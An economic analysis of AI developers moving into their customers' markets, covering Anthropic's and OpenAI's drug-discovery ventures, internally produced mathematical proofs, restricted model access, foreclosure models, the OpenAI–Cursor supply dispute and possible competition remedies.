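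The contrast between Intel and Amazon probably carries over best to AI. Developers should be quickest to enter markets where they depend little on their customers' investments. Coding tools are an example. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a model of how AI suppliers might disadvantage rivals, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's API. In medicine, a developer needs other companies to build laboratories and run trials, so it has more to lose by driving them away.

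Customers of AI models also have an advantage that most Amazon sellers lacked, because they can often switch suppliers. If enough of them switched whenever a developer entered their field, the developer would lose a lot in fees. But switching protects a laboratory only by keeping further information from its old supplier. That supplier can still look for the same molecule and may already know where to start.

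## What AI companies do now in drug discovery and mathematics

Anthropic bought two biotechnology firms in 2026, set up a biology laboratory and started its own drug programmes, while still selling Claude to most of the large drug companies. In mathematics, several of the best-known results of autumn 2026 came from models that their developers had not released. A developer can do mathematics entirely on its own computers, but drug research still depends on outside laboratories. Nobody can own a theorem, whereas a patent can keep a drug in one company's hands for many years.

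### Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic entered the field as a supplier in October 2025, when it launched Claude for Life Sciences. The product connects Claude to the databases and software that biologists use. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said he wanted Claude to handle a sizeable share of the world's research in biology and medicine, as it already did in coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*.

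That start-up was Coefficient Bio, which Anthropic bought in April 2026. It had fewer than ten people, so the reported price was more than $40 million per person. Anthropic was probably paying mainly for the knowledge of those people, who joined Kauderer-Abrams's group but can still leave.

Anthropic then announced that it would look for drugs itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that the programmes cover research before human trials, on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic said this suited its mission, and that first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the industry. If so, even a failed drug programme could benefit Anthropic, because it might reveal where Claude makes mistakes and help Anthropic improve the model that every customer uses.

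Profit from the drugs is a less convincing motive. Liu Jia (2026) cites Deloitte's estimates for 20 large drug companies in *A "One-Person Drug Company" Acquired by Anthropic*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The average cost of bringing a drug to market reached $2.67 billion in 2025. The forecast annual return on drugs in late development was 7%, or 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes treatments. A company with better tools might earn a higher return, but Anthropic could spend the money on chips instead.

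Working on neglected diseases makes Anthropic less of a threat to its customers, at least for now. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* says that drug companies may still worry about a technology company selling its own medicines, but that it is far too early for sweeping conclusions.

Anthropic has also started to do its own experiments. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed in September that the company had a physical laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* described a project in which outside firms made and tested what Claude designed. Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14 of them. Between 22% and 35% of the designs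 worked. If designs succeeded or failed independently, a laboratory that tested ten at the 22% rate would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked. Finding a protein that binds is only an early step towards a drug, but this step used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target.

### A drug company with one employee

In July 2026 Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. The firm was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. Eleven outside laboratories ran the experiments. Claude handled much of their coordination, including contracts, logistics and scheduling, according to Long Yue's article *Anthropic Charges Into AI Drug Development* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. One of the treatments went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months.

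*A Drug Company With Only One Person* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Zimubang, describes how Mithril's antibody works and how it performed in mice. In these diseases, muscle cells lose their connection to the surrounding tissue. The antibody restores it by attaching to the cell at one end and the tissue at the other. Mice on the highest dose did about twice as well as untreated mice on grip and some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If that group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a survival gap at least that large in the drug's favour in about one in seven experiments, so the deaths by themselves are weak evidence.

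Until July, Mithril was a good example of research spreading outwards. Tranbarger set the direction, made the plans and judged the results. He didn't need a laboratory or an operations department, because he could buy experiments from other firms and use Claude to manage the contracts. This fits Coase's argument that cheaper contracting lets people buy from others what they would otherwise organise inside a firm. Mithril is much weaker evidence that AI can invent a treatment, because in the published accounts Claude mostly coordinated work, handled data and helped plan experiments.

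The purchase made Mithril's two projects some of Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes, and Tranbarger now runs them as an Anthropic employee. The experiments may have changed very little, but Anthropic can now decide whether to continue, sell or shelve the projects.

AI made it easier for one person to start a drug company, but it did not remove the reasons for selling one. Mithril had seed funding from Atlas Venture, an investment firm, but would have needed much more money to continue alone, since Anthropic expects human trials to begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Small biotechnology firms usually sell to a large drug company before the expensive trials. Mithril instead sold to Anthropic, its AI supplier, which had the money but no experience of running trials.

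### Partners and ordinary customers

Most of Anthropic's drug work is still with other companies. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six organisations that the company's scientists have worked with closely. Long summarises the results.

| Partner | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning genetic instructions for immune cells that attack cancer | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version and produced about 10 times as many receptors |
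| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies against food allergies | About 35,000 designs in a month; of those tested early, three beat the existing standard drug at removing an allergy-causing molecule from cells |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving drug candidates | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best bound more than 10 times as strongly |
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents | Found all 11 problems that reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, and 7 possible new ones |
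| The Column Group | Setting up Pleiades, a company meant to run many drug programmes with a small team | Assessed 45 pairs of diseases and drug targets |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Planning early clinical trials | One prompt produced a first analysis that usually takes days |

The partners brought the diseases to work on, the laboratories and much of the data, so the research remained largely theirs even where Claude produced the designs. BigHat's figure is for the best of about a thousand variants and is a poor guide to the typical one. Liu notes that stronger binding or more receptors in a laboratory test do not show that a drug will help patients.

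Enveda's result is less dramatic, but its value is easier to estimate. The company's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75% of their time on documents, and Claude cut the time people needed for one kind of review by 89%. If it saved as much on all their paperwork, a chemist could do the same job in about a third of the time, with 25% of the original hours going to other work and about 8% to documents. That is an upper limit, since the test covered only that kind of review. Enveda would benefit from the saved time even if its drugs failed, so it has little reason to give Anthropic a share in them.

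Beyond these six partners, Anthropic's customers include nine of the ten largest drug companies, according to Liu's account of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each paid at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September. That is a low threshold, since two typical members of OpenAI's research staff would use about that much AI in a month at the rate OpenAI reported in November. These figures don't show how much of the drug companies' research depends on Claude. Anthropic has not disclosed its total revenue from the life sciences.

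Some customers have made larger commitments. Bristol Myers Squibb planned to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers to deploy Anthropic's Claude AI model* (2026). Novo Nordisk, which already worked with OpenAI, will also use Claude Science, Anthropic's research platform, according to Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026). Using two suppliers makes it harder for either one to exploit a drug company's dependence on it.

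Outside research is much less visible than these announcements suggest. A developer has good reason to publicise a successful drug project, while a drug company may keep one secret until it files a patent. If nine drug companies each ran 200 projects with AI and announced two each, while a developer ran ten and announced eight, the developer would account for 31% of the announced projects but less than 1% of all projects. Academic work can also go unnoticed, although some of it is meant to be public. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) describes a grant scheme for outside scientists, in which those working on one group of projects will publish their outputs through the Monarch Initiative, a rare-disease database project.

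### OpenAI and Isomorphic Labs

OpenAI has concentrated on selling tools. In April 2026 it released GPT‑Rosalind, a model specialised for biology and drug discovery (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

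Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished genetic sequences. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of earlier human scores for predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile for designing new ones. But picking the best of the ten required knowing the right answers, so a laboratory with a new problem would have to run experiments to find out which submission to trust.

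In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose AI agents monitor studies, track timelines and warn of delays. Tranbarger used Claude for these kinds of task at Mithril. OpenAI is adding Orchestra's technology to the Rosalind products, so the purchase could help more small firms manage outside laboratories. Buying Mithril, by contrast, gave Anthropic particular drugs. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that OpenAI did not disclose the price.

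Alphabet, Google's parent company, does its drug research through a separate company, Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic grew out of Google DeepMind and builds on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. According to Liu, it develops its own drug-design platform and works with Eli Lilly and Novartis. In November, Capsul News reported in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) that Isomorphic had raised a record $5 billion and signed a research deal with Merck two days later. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reportedly also separated its drug business, Anew Labs, which raised about $290 million.

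A separate company can raise money from investors willing to wait for drugs to be developed, without asking the parent's other shareholders to wait too. It can also hire managers who know the industry. But this arrangement makes it harder to say whether the research is inside the parent, since outside investors own part of it and drug companies supply some of the projects.

Liu quotes someone at XtalPi, an AI drug discovery company, who says that developers of general models lack private experimental data and the means to make and test molecules. This person thinks these developers can't realistically build a complete laboratory system, so they have to work with specialists. XtalPi is such a specialist and has an interest in making this claim, but Anthropic's reliance on outside laboratories supports it so far. A developer could also buy what it lacks. Ellis-Taitt cites Edward Kliphuis of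 the investment firm Sofinnova, who expects a frontier developer to buy a whole drug company in 2027.

### Royalties and payment by results

An AI developer can seek a share of a drug company's discoveries without buying the company. OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that OpenAI might take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, as The Information reported. On 3 February, Sam Altman described an arrangement in which OpenAI would pay for a drug company's use of its models in return for a royalty. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

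Albergotti (2026) argued in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, an article in the news outlet Semafor, that drug companies would refuse the proposal. He wrote that candidates designed with AI do better in the first phase of human trials, which tests safety, but are no more likely to win approval. Trials are the bottleneck, so a supplier that only helps with discovery has little claim on the final product. He compared the offer to giving the novelist Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of his next book.

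The comparison is convincing for a company that can afford its own tokens and has several equally good models to choose from, but less so for a start-up that needs millions of dollars of computing power and has no money. Altman presented the idea as an investment for such cases, because he expects AI-assisted science to require a lot of capital.

A rough calculation shows how much a developer could offer. Suppose a successful drug sells $1 billion a year for ten years, so a 1% royalty pays $10 million a year. Figures from Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, quoted in The Decoder, imply an 8% chance of success and a development time of twelve years. At a discount rate of 13% a year, the royalty is worth about $1 million today. A drug company that could buy the same help for $200,000 in tokens would rather pay the fee. A start-up without $200,000 might accept the royalty, giving up about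 five times the fee in expected value.

Narasimhan thinks better AI could double the chance of success and cut development to seven or eight years. With a 16% chance of success and eight years of development, the same royalty would be worth about $3.3 million. If models improved trial results, the developer would also have a stronger claim to a share. Albergotti's objection therefore depends on AI continuing to help mainly with discovery. As of April 2026, no drug designed entirely by AI had completed the last phase of trials before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

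OpenAI has since published a list of ordinary prices for its specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, effective October 2026. Neither OpenAI's announcement of the model nor Mills's report on its work with Novo Nordisk and Moderna mentions a royalty. Drug companies often keep contract terms confidential, so a private royalty agreement could exist, but nothing public about these deals suggests that the idea has moved beyond a proposal.

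### Mathematics inside the developers

In October 2026, OpenAI used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once, with at most three variables in each condition. If the hypothesis were true, any method for solving every such puzzle would take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

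Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its result. Two developers therefore had the same discovery at nearly the same time. If it had been a valuable trade secret, neither could have counted on being its only owner for long.

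Unreleased models also produced other results. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal model found a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The same day, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of certain objects in number theory. A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

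The main exception among these results came from a start-up, Physical Superintelligence. In November it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up problems without special structure. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. An outside company directed the work, but the system used a non-public Anthropic model, so the company needed Anthropic's permission to use it.

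| Case | Who or what did most of the work | Who directed it | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril before its sale | Eleven laboratories, with Claude coordinating | Its founder | Mithril |
| Mithril after its sale | Probably much the same | The same person, now an Anthropic employee | Anthropic |
| Developers' own proofs | Unreleased models | Developers' staff, outside mathematicians or the models themselves | Nobody |
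| The Aaronson–Ambainis proof | An Anthropic model in the start-up's system | Physical Superintelligence | Nobody |

### Why developers have an advantage in mathematics

Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they need not check every line of the proof. A developer can therefore let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the few that pass.

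Suppose a model proves a theorem once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs a customer $100. The customer should expect to spend about $100,000. If the developer's computing costs are half its prices, it can do the same work for about $50,000. If it also has an unreleased model that succeeds once in every 100 attempts, at the same computing cost per attempt, it needs only about $5,000. Computing is nearly all of the cost, so cheaper chips and a better model reduce the developer's total cost almost proportionally.

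In drug development, the same $50,000 saving would hardly matter next to the cost of trials. A better model could save far more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, but its developer would have to wait years to find out whether it had. In mathematics, the developer can find out within days how well the model did, then improve it and try again.

In mathematics, a developer's advantage is mainly in getting a result first. Once it publishes a proof, any mathematician can use, simplify or extend it, as happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The developer gains a reputation and evidence that its model works, but no royalty. Concentration of mathematical research therefore matters less commercially than it would in medicine, though it still gives developers more influence over which problems receive the most attention.

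Published proofs also give little idea of how often the models fail, because a developer can try thousands of problems and announce only those it solves. A mathematician who uses an ordinary subscription to prove a small step in a paper may mention the AI's help only in the acknowledgements, if at all. Developers could therefore be responsible for most of the famous results even if outside users do most of the AI-assisted mathematics.

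### Restricted models for selected users

Anthropic's arrangement with Physical Superintelligence shows that an unreleased model can still have outside users. Anthropic did this on a larger scale with Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026. It gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to its Claude Mythos Preview model instead of putting it on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools.

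Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products that compete with Claude, were among the first participants, so keeping rivals away from the model was evidently not the main purpose. The security argument could also be tested, because participants could report whether the model found serious flaws. But a restriction made for good reasons can still give the developer an advantage. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in its own protein-design project, which was unrelated to software security. A biology laboratory outside the programme could not do the same while the restriction lasted.

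In biology, developers restrict access because knowledge that helps design a medicine may also help design a pathogen. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations that pass a review. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure system. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives trusted institutions its strongest models with looser safety limits on biological questions.

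A large drug company already has security staff and compliance procedures, while a firm like Mithril would have to set them up or rely on a partner's. Such a review can therefore exclude a small laboratory with a harmless project because it lacks the right paperwork. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to American businesses and in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, but applicants still need that paperwork.

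## Market power when the supplier of the model is also a rival

Anthropic, which sells Claude to drug companies, now has drug programmes of its own. Makers of coding tools were buying models from competitors earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools. A supplier that competes with its customers might refuse to serve them, or give them slower service or a weaker model, which economists call foreclosure. But a company that supplies both the model and the product built on it may also charge customers less than two separate companies would.

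### One margin instead of two

Suppose only one developer has a model good enough for a chemistry program, and only one software firm makes such a program. Each user costs the developer 20 in computing, and the software firm's only cost is the fee it pays the developer for each user. At a price of *P*, the program attracts 100 − *P* users. The developer makes the most profit by charging the software firm 60 per user, and the software firm then makes the most profit by charging each user 80. The program gets 20 users, so the developer's profit is 40 × 20 = 800 and the software firm's is 20 × 20 = 400.

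If one company owned both, an extra user would cost it 20 instead of 60. It would cut the price to 60, get 40 users and earn 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 1,200 for the two firms together. The separate firms charge more than the price that would maximize their combined profit, because each ignores how much its own margin reduces the other's profit.

The firms could get the same result without merging. If the developer charged 20 per user plus a fixed fee between 800 and 1,200, the software firm would set its price at 60 and both would gain. But the developer would have to negotiate a fee with each customer, whereas it can publish a price per token once.

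Now suppose that many software firms sell equally good chemistry programs. Competition stops them from adding a margin, so the developer can charge them 60, users pay 60, and the developer earns the full 1,600 without selling a program itself. A monopolist of an input can collect only one monopoly profit, which it can get through the input's price. From the 1950s, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago used this argument to question restrictions on mergers between suppliers and their customers. The monopolist even has reason to welcome firms that use the input better than it does. If the developer's own program cost an extra 10 per user to run, its best price would be 65 and it would earn 35 × 35 = 1,225 instead of 1,600.

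### When the single-profit argument fails

The argument assumes that the developer can charge each group of customers the most profitable price. A developer that sells by the token charges chemists and programmers the same rate, which may be below the most profitable one for chemists. Suppose this uniform pricing keeps the charge at 40 per chemistry user. Competing chemistry programs then sell for 40 and attract 60 users, and the developer earns 20 per user, or 1,200 in total. It could earn 1,600 by cutting off those programs and selling its own for 60. Amazon's uniform commissions create a similar incentive.

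The reason for the low price matters, though. If the developer charges 40 because a competitor sells an equally good model for 40, the programs it cuts off will switch to that competitor, and the developer will lose its 1,200 and gain nothing.

The argument also assumes that the software firms' products are interchangeable. A program with loyal users can keep a margin that a uniform token price does not capture. A software firm with many users can also gather the data and money to train its own model and become a competing supplier, so a developer might accept lower profits now to prevent that.

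### The trade between API revenue and captured customers

A developer can foreclose a rival without cutting off supply completely. It can slow the model's responses to the rival, limit how many requests the rival can make, or keep new features for its own product. Besanson models when this would be profitable for a supplier that also sells an application.

Suppose each subscriber to a rival's coding tool brings the developer $8 a month in API profit, and each subscriber to its own tool brings $25. If poor service drives 1,000 subscribers away from the rival, the developer loses $8,000 a month. It breaks even if 320 of them move to its own tool, and profits if more do.

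In Besanson's model, the supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

α*m* *S*[(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p*ρη / *q*

Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, *m* is the supplier's margin on its own application, *S* is that application's market share, and *s* is each rival's share. On the right, *p* is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, *q* is the quality of service to rivals, and η is the percentage by which ρ rises when *q* rises by 1%. The left side is what the supplier gains in its application business from the difference in service, and the right side is the API revenue it loses because fewer rivals buy from it. The gap equals the left side minus the right, all divided by γ, which measures how much good service costs to provide.

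| If this rises | The gap in service | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| α, dependence on the model's service | Widens | Users notice the difference more |
| *m*, margin on the supplier's own application | Widens | Each captured customer is worth more |
| *p*, API price | Narrows | Each lost rival costs more revenue |
| η, rivals' sensitivity to service | Narrows | The supplier loses more rivals |
| γ, cost of good service | Narrows | Favouring its own application costs the supplier more |

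A gap can arise without the supplier harming anyone. If its application has 40% of the market and a rival has 5%, the bracket is 0.60 + 0.05. The 0.60 is the gain from improving its own application, which any firm would want, and only the 0.05 comes from making the rival's worse. An auditor who found a gap would still have to check whether rivals' service had become worse.

Hold-up can also take the form of worse service after rivals have committed to a supplier. Suppose a rival earns 50 a month with its current supplier and could earn 45 with another, but switching would cost the equivalent of 12 a month. Switching would leave the rival with 33, so the supplier can let service decline until the rival earns that little before the rival has any reason to leave.

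In research, the supplier's "application" could be its own discovery programme. The model's service determines most of the result in mathematics or software, but a drug also depends on laboratories and trials, so α is lower for drugs. However, the margin on a successful drug can be very large, and a laboratory that has built its work around one model cannot switch quickly. Besanson's condition therefore gives no general answer for medicine.

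### Better models for selected customers

Besanson extends the economic model to suppliers that reserve their best AI model for selected customers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the best model and the one on general sale, as a share of the best model's ability. If the two score 80 and 60 on a test, τ is 20/80 = 0.25. The share of paying customers without access to the best model is κ. The supplier's gain from foreclosure rises with either τ or κ, as long as the other is above zero.

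Besanson proposes examining a restriction more closely when τ × κ exceeds 0.2 and the supplier has not adequately explained it. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted under Project Glasswing, τ × κ was between 0.24 and 0.38 in cybersecurity. Besanson still considers that restriction legitimate because Anthropic published its reasons, gave competitors access and committed to a wider release once it had safeguards. The case shows a weakness in κ, which measures how many customers are excluded but not which ones. Excluding 95% of customers while admitting every rival would be much less worrying than excluding only the rivals.

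Because this model assumes a single dominant supplier, the advantage from a restricted AI model lasts until that supplier chooses to release it. In a market with several frontier developers, the advantage also ends when another developer releases an equally good model. Besanson acknowledges that the market had three major suppliers to businesses in April 2026, and that software for routing requests between models makes it easier to leave any of them.

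The numbers in the paper deserve less weight than the mechanism. Besanson chose several parameters by judgement and calls the results a comparison of risks rather than estimates. The paper reports a gap of 0.27 for Google on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the values listed for Google, the left side of the condition is at most about 0.08 for any market shares and the right side is at least 0.19, so the formula gives no positive gap.

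The paper also estimates the annual loss to society at $66 billion, with a range of $35 billion to $95 billion. Its estimate for ChatGPT is $16 billion, which is 900 million users multiplied by an assumed loss of about $18 each. These figures illustrate how large the loss could be if the assumptions were right, but they are not evidence that any supplier is treating its rivals worse.

### A merger that removes a fee and a choice

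In Besanson's account, the supplier harms the firms that buy from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different drawback of integration, that a firm owned by one developer may be unable to use another's model.

In the paper's model, a developer licenses its AI model to a firm that adapts it for users, and a second developer offers an alternative in the next period. Adapting the first AI model gives the firm experience that makes further work on it cheaper, but the first developer's published tools and documentation also make the second one cheaper to adapt. If the first developer and the firm merge, the licence fee disappears, so the firm invests more in adaptation from the start, but it has to keep using the first AI model.

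Integration is better when experience with one model is valuable and does not carry over to others. When experience matters little, the loss of choice can outweigh the saved fee. In the paper's illustrative example, published tools cut the cost of adapting the second model by 60%. With the same values, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit only if experience cuts the cost of adapting the first model by more than about 44%, and users gain only if the cut is more than about 52%. Between about 44% and 52%, the firms would want to merge even though their users would lose.

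If coding agents make it easier to move work between models, more of the experience gained with one model will carry over to another, and the case for integration will weaken. A merged firm can also avoid much of the loss by keeping access to other developers' models. Xu and colleagues find that society is better off when the merged firm can use another developer's model for some of its work than when it must use its own for everything.

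They assume that the two AI models are equally capable, so the second model's only advantage is that it is cheaper to adapt. If it were also more capable, the loss from being unable to switch would be larger. Their economic model includes only one firm that builds applications, so it cannot show how a merger affects competing applications, which is the subject of Besanson's model.

### Coding tools and the Cursor case

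Coding tools are the clearest current example of model developers competing with their own customers. According to Besanson, in early 2026 Anthropic had 32% of business use of language-model APIs, and Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. Cursor, Replit and other competitors built their tools on Anthropic's API. As of April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave these competitors.

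Customers would find it hard to tell whether a supplier was deliberately neglecting a model or was short of chips, because the effects would look much the same. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately.

The best-documented dispute over access involves OpenAI and Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models in the meantime.

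OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models, although some accounts treat that access as having ended. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), confirms the reversal. The editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family.

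OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired, because of distrust. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also wanted assurance about how people would use Astra, its forthcoming model. But OpenAI had a commercial motive as well, because its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor, and SpaceX develops models that compete with OpenAI's. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin's August story, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

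The eventual agreement fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well. It includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and Codex and Grok Build still compete. But a supplier trying to weaken a rival might also settle once it had won better terms or the lost API revenue began to look too large. The cutoff would have made Cursor less convenient, but programmers could still have used OpenAI's models there during the planned transition by connecting their own API accounts at standard prices.

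For research firms, the most important detail may be that the contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. A biotechnology firm with a similar clause could lose access to its model if it sold itself to a rival of the model's developer. The rival developer would probably pay less for the firm, or have to move the firm's research to its own model first.

SpaceX could also favour its own models without removing OpenAI's. Besanson shows that when software chooses between tools for the user, its supplier has more reason to favour its own tools if users are inattentive and outsiders cannot see how the software chooses. If an editor offered every model but sent most requests to Grok by default, OpenAI's models would still be available but would reach few of the editor's users.

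### Clauses against competing models

The Cursor dispute was partly about a common clause in supply contracts that forbids customers to train competing models on a supplier's outputs. OpenAI describes its own terms as similar to xAI's. Such a clause protects a developer from distillation, but it also keeps customers from becoming suppliers.

In scientific work, the boundary between using a frontier model's outputs and competing with its supplier is unclear. Suppose a battery laboratory has a frontier model plan 50,000 experiments and interpret the results, then uses the data to train its own small model to predict which materials will work. The data come from the laboratory's instruments, but the frontier model selected the measurements and labelled the results. The small model could save the laboratory most of its spending on tokens. Whether the laboratory may train it depends on how the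 contract defines outputs and competition.

A clause that bars customers from competing with any of the supplier's products would be more restrictive, because it would cover more activities each time the supplier entered a new field. A biotechnology firm might build an in-house model for designing antibodies when its supplier sells nothing similar, and the supplier might launch a competing product a few months later.

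Banning all such clauses would also harm outside researchers, because developers that could not prevent distillation by contract would have more reason to keep their best models for themselves. A narrower rule could let a developer forbid customers to train general-purpose models on the developer's outputs, but require it to allow specialised models based mainly on a customer's own data.

### Whether developers have to move into applications

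Disputes like the one over Cursor will become more common if developers cannot make lasting profits from selling API access. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that they can't, because competition between similar models should push the price of a token towards the cost of producing it. Railways, airlines and telephone networks created enormous value, but most of it went to the businesses that used them. Companies that sell software to businesses have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave.

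Narayanan and Kapur overstate how much revenue the AI industry would need to recover its investment. They estimate that at a net profit margin of 5%, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years would take annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. But net profit is what remains after a company has deducted the cost of its data centres over their working lives, so they count that cost twice. The argument about competition depends on several developers staying level with each other and on chips becoming less scarce, not on this estimate.

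One forecast is that AI developers will sell applications, redesign customers' work, and eventually offer AI agents as "digital workers". Its example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent that had worked in a laboratory for two years might have a record of why 300 experiments failed. If the laboratory could not transfer that record to another supplier's agent, it might stay with its current supplier even after a better model appeared. In this account, customers come to depend on an application even though the underlying models remain interchangeable.

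This gives developers a reason to enter their customers' markets, but not necessarily to foreclose them. Competition between models has two opposite effects in Besanson's condition. It lowers the API price, so a developer loses less profit when a rival leaves. In the coding example, if API profit fell from $8 to $2 per subscriber, the developer would break even if 80 of the rival's 1,000 lost subscribers moved to its tool, rather than 320. But competition also lets the rival switch to another model before it loses many subscribers. The danger of foreclosure is greatest when API margins are thin but customers have built so much around one model that they can't switch quickly.

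Model developers also don't have to move into applications while chips are scarce and the best models command a premium. Anthropic, for example, still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026. Developers that do move into applications have to compete with companies such as Microsoft, which already has contracts with most large businesses and can add AI to software those businesses use every day.

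### What competition authorities have done

Authorities began by studying the ties between AI developers and their largest backers. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on AI partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. According to Xu and colleagues, the report documented wide differences among the partnerships in ownership stakes, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. A 2024 report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined switching costs and the ability to move work between models. Narayanan and Kapur wrote in 2026 that both authorities seemed to have concentrated on the lower layers of the industry and should pay more attention to applications.

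Regulatory scrutiny may already have changed how some companies behave. In March 2026, Microsoft made Claude available across much of its Copilot assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's models. Besanson attributes this partly to competition from Claude and Gemini and partly to pressure under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms can favour their own services. These causes are hard to separate because Microsoft's customers were also asking for a choice of good models.

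### Remedies and their costs

Besanson recommends requiring a dominant supplier to give similar customers the same service as its own applications. Auditors would send identical requests through the supplier's own product and through its API, then compare speed, errors and limits. They would have to allow for some difference, because the supplier's product may add instructions, searches or stored answers that the API lacks. The rule would need to be strict enough to prevent foreclosure without discouraging suppliers from improving their own products.

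For research, the larger problem is that this duty covers a developer's products but not its internal research. A developer could give every drug company the same service as its own chemistry application, yet let its internal drug programme use an unreleased model. Besanson's rule on restricted models covers only differences between customers, so it does not apply to a developer's own scientists. Extending the rule to them would force a developer either to release models sooner, possibly before it had finished safety tests, or to delay its own research.

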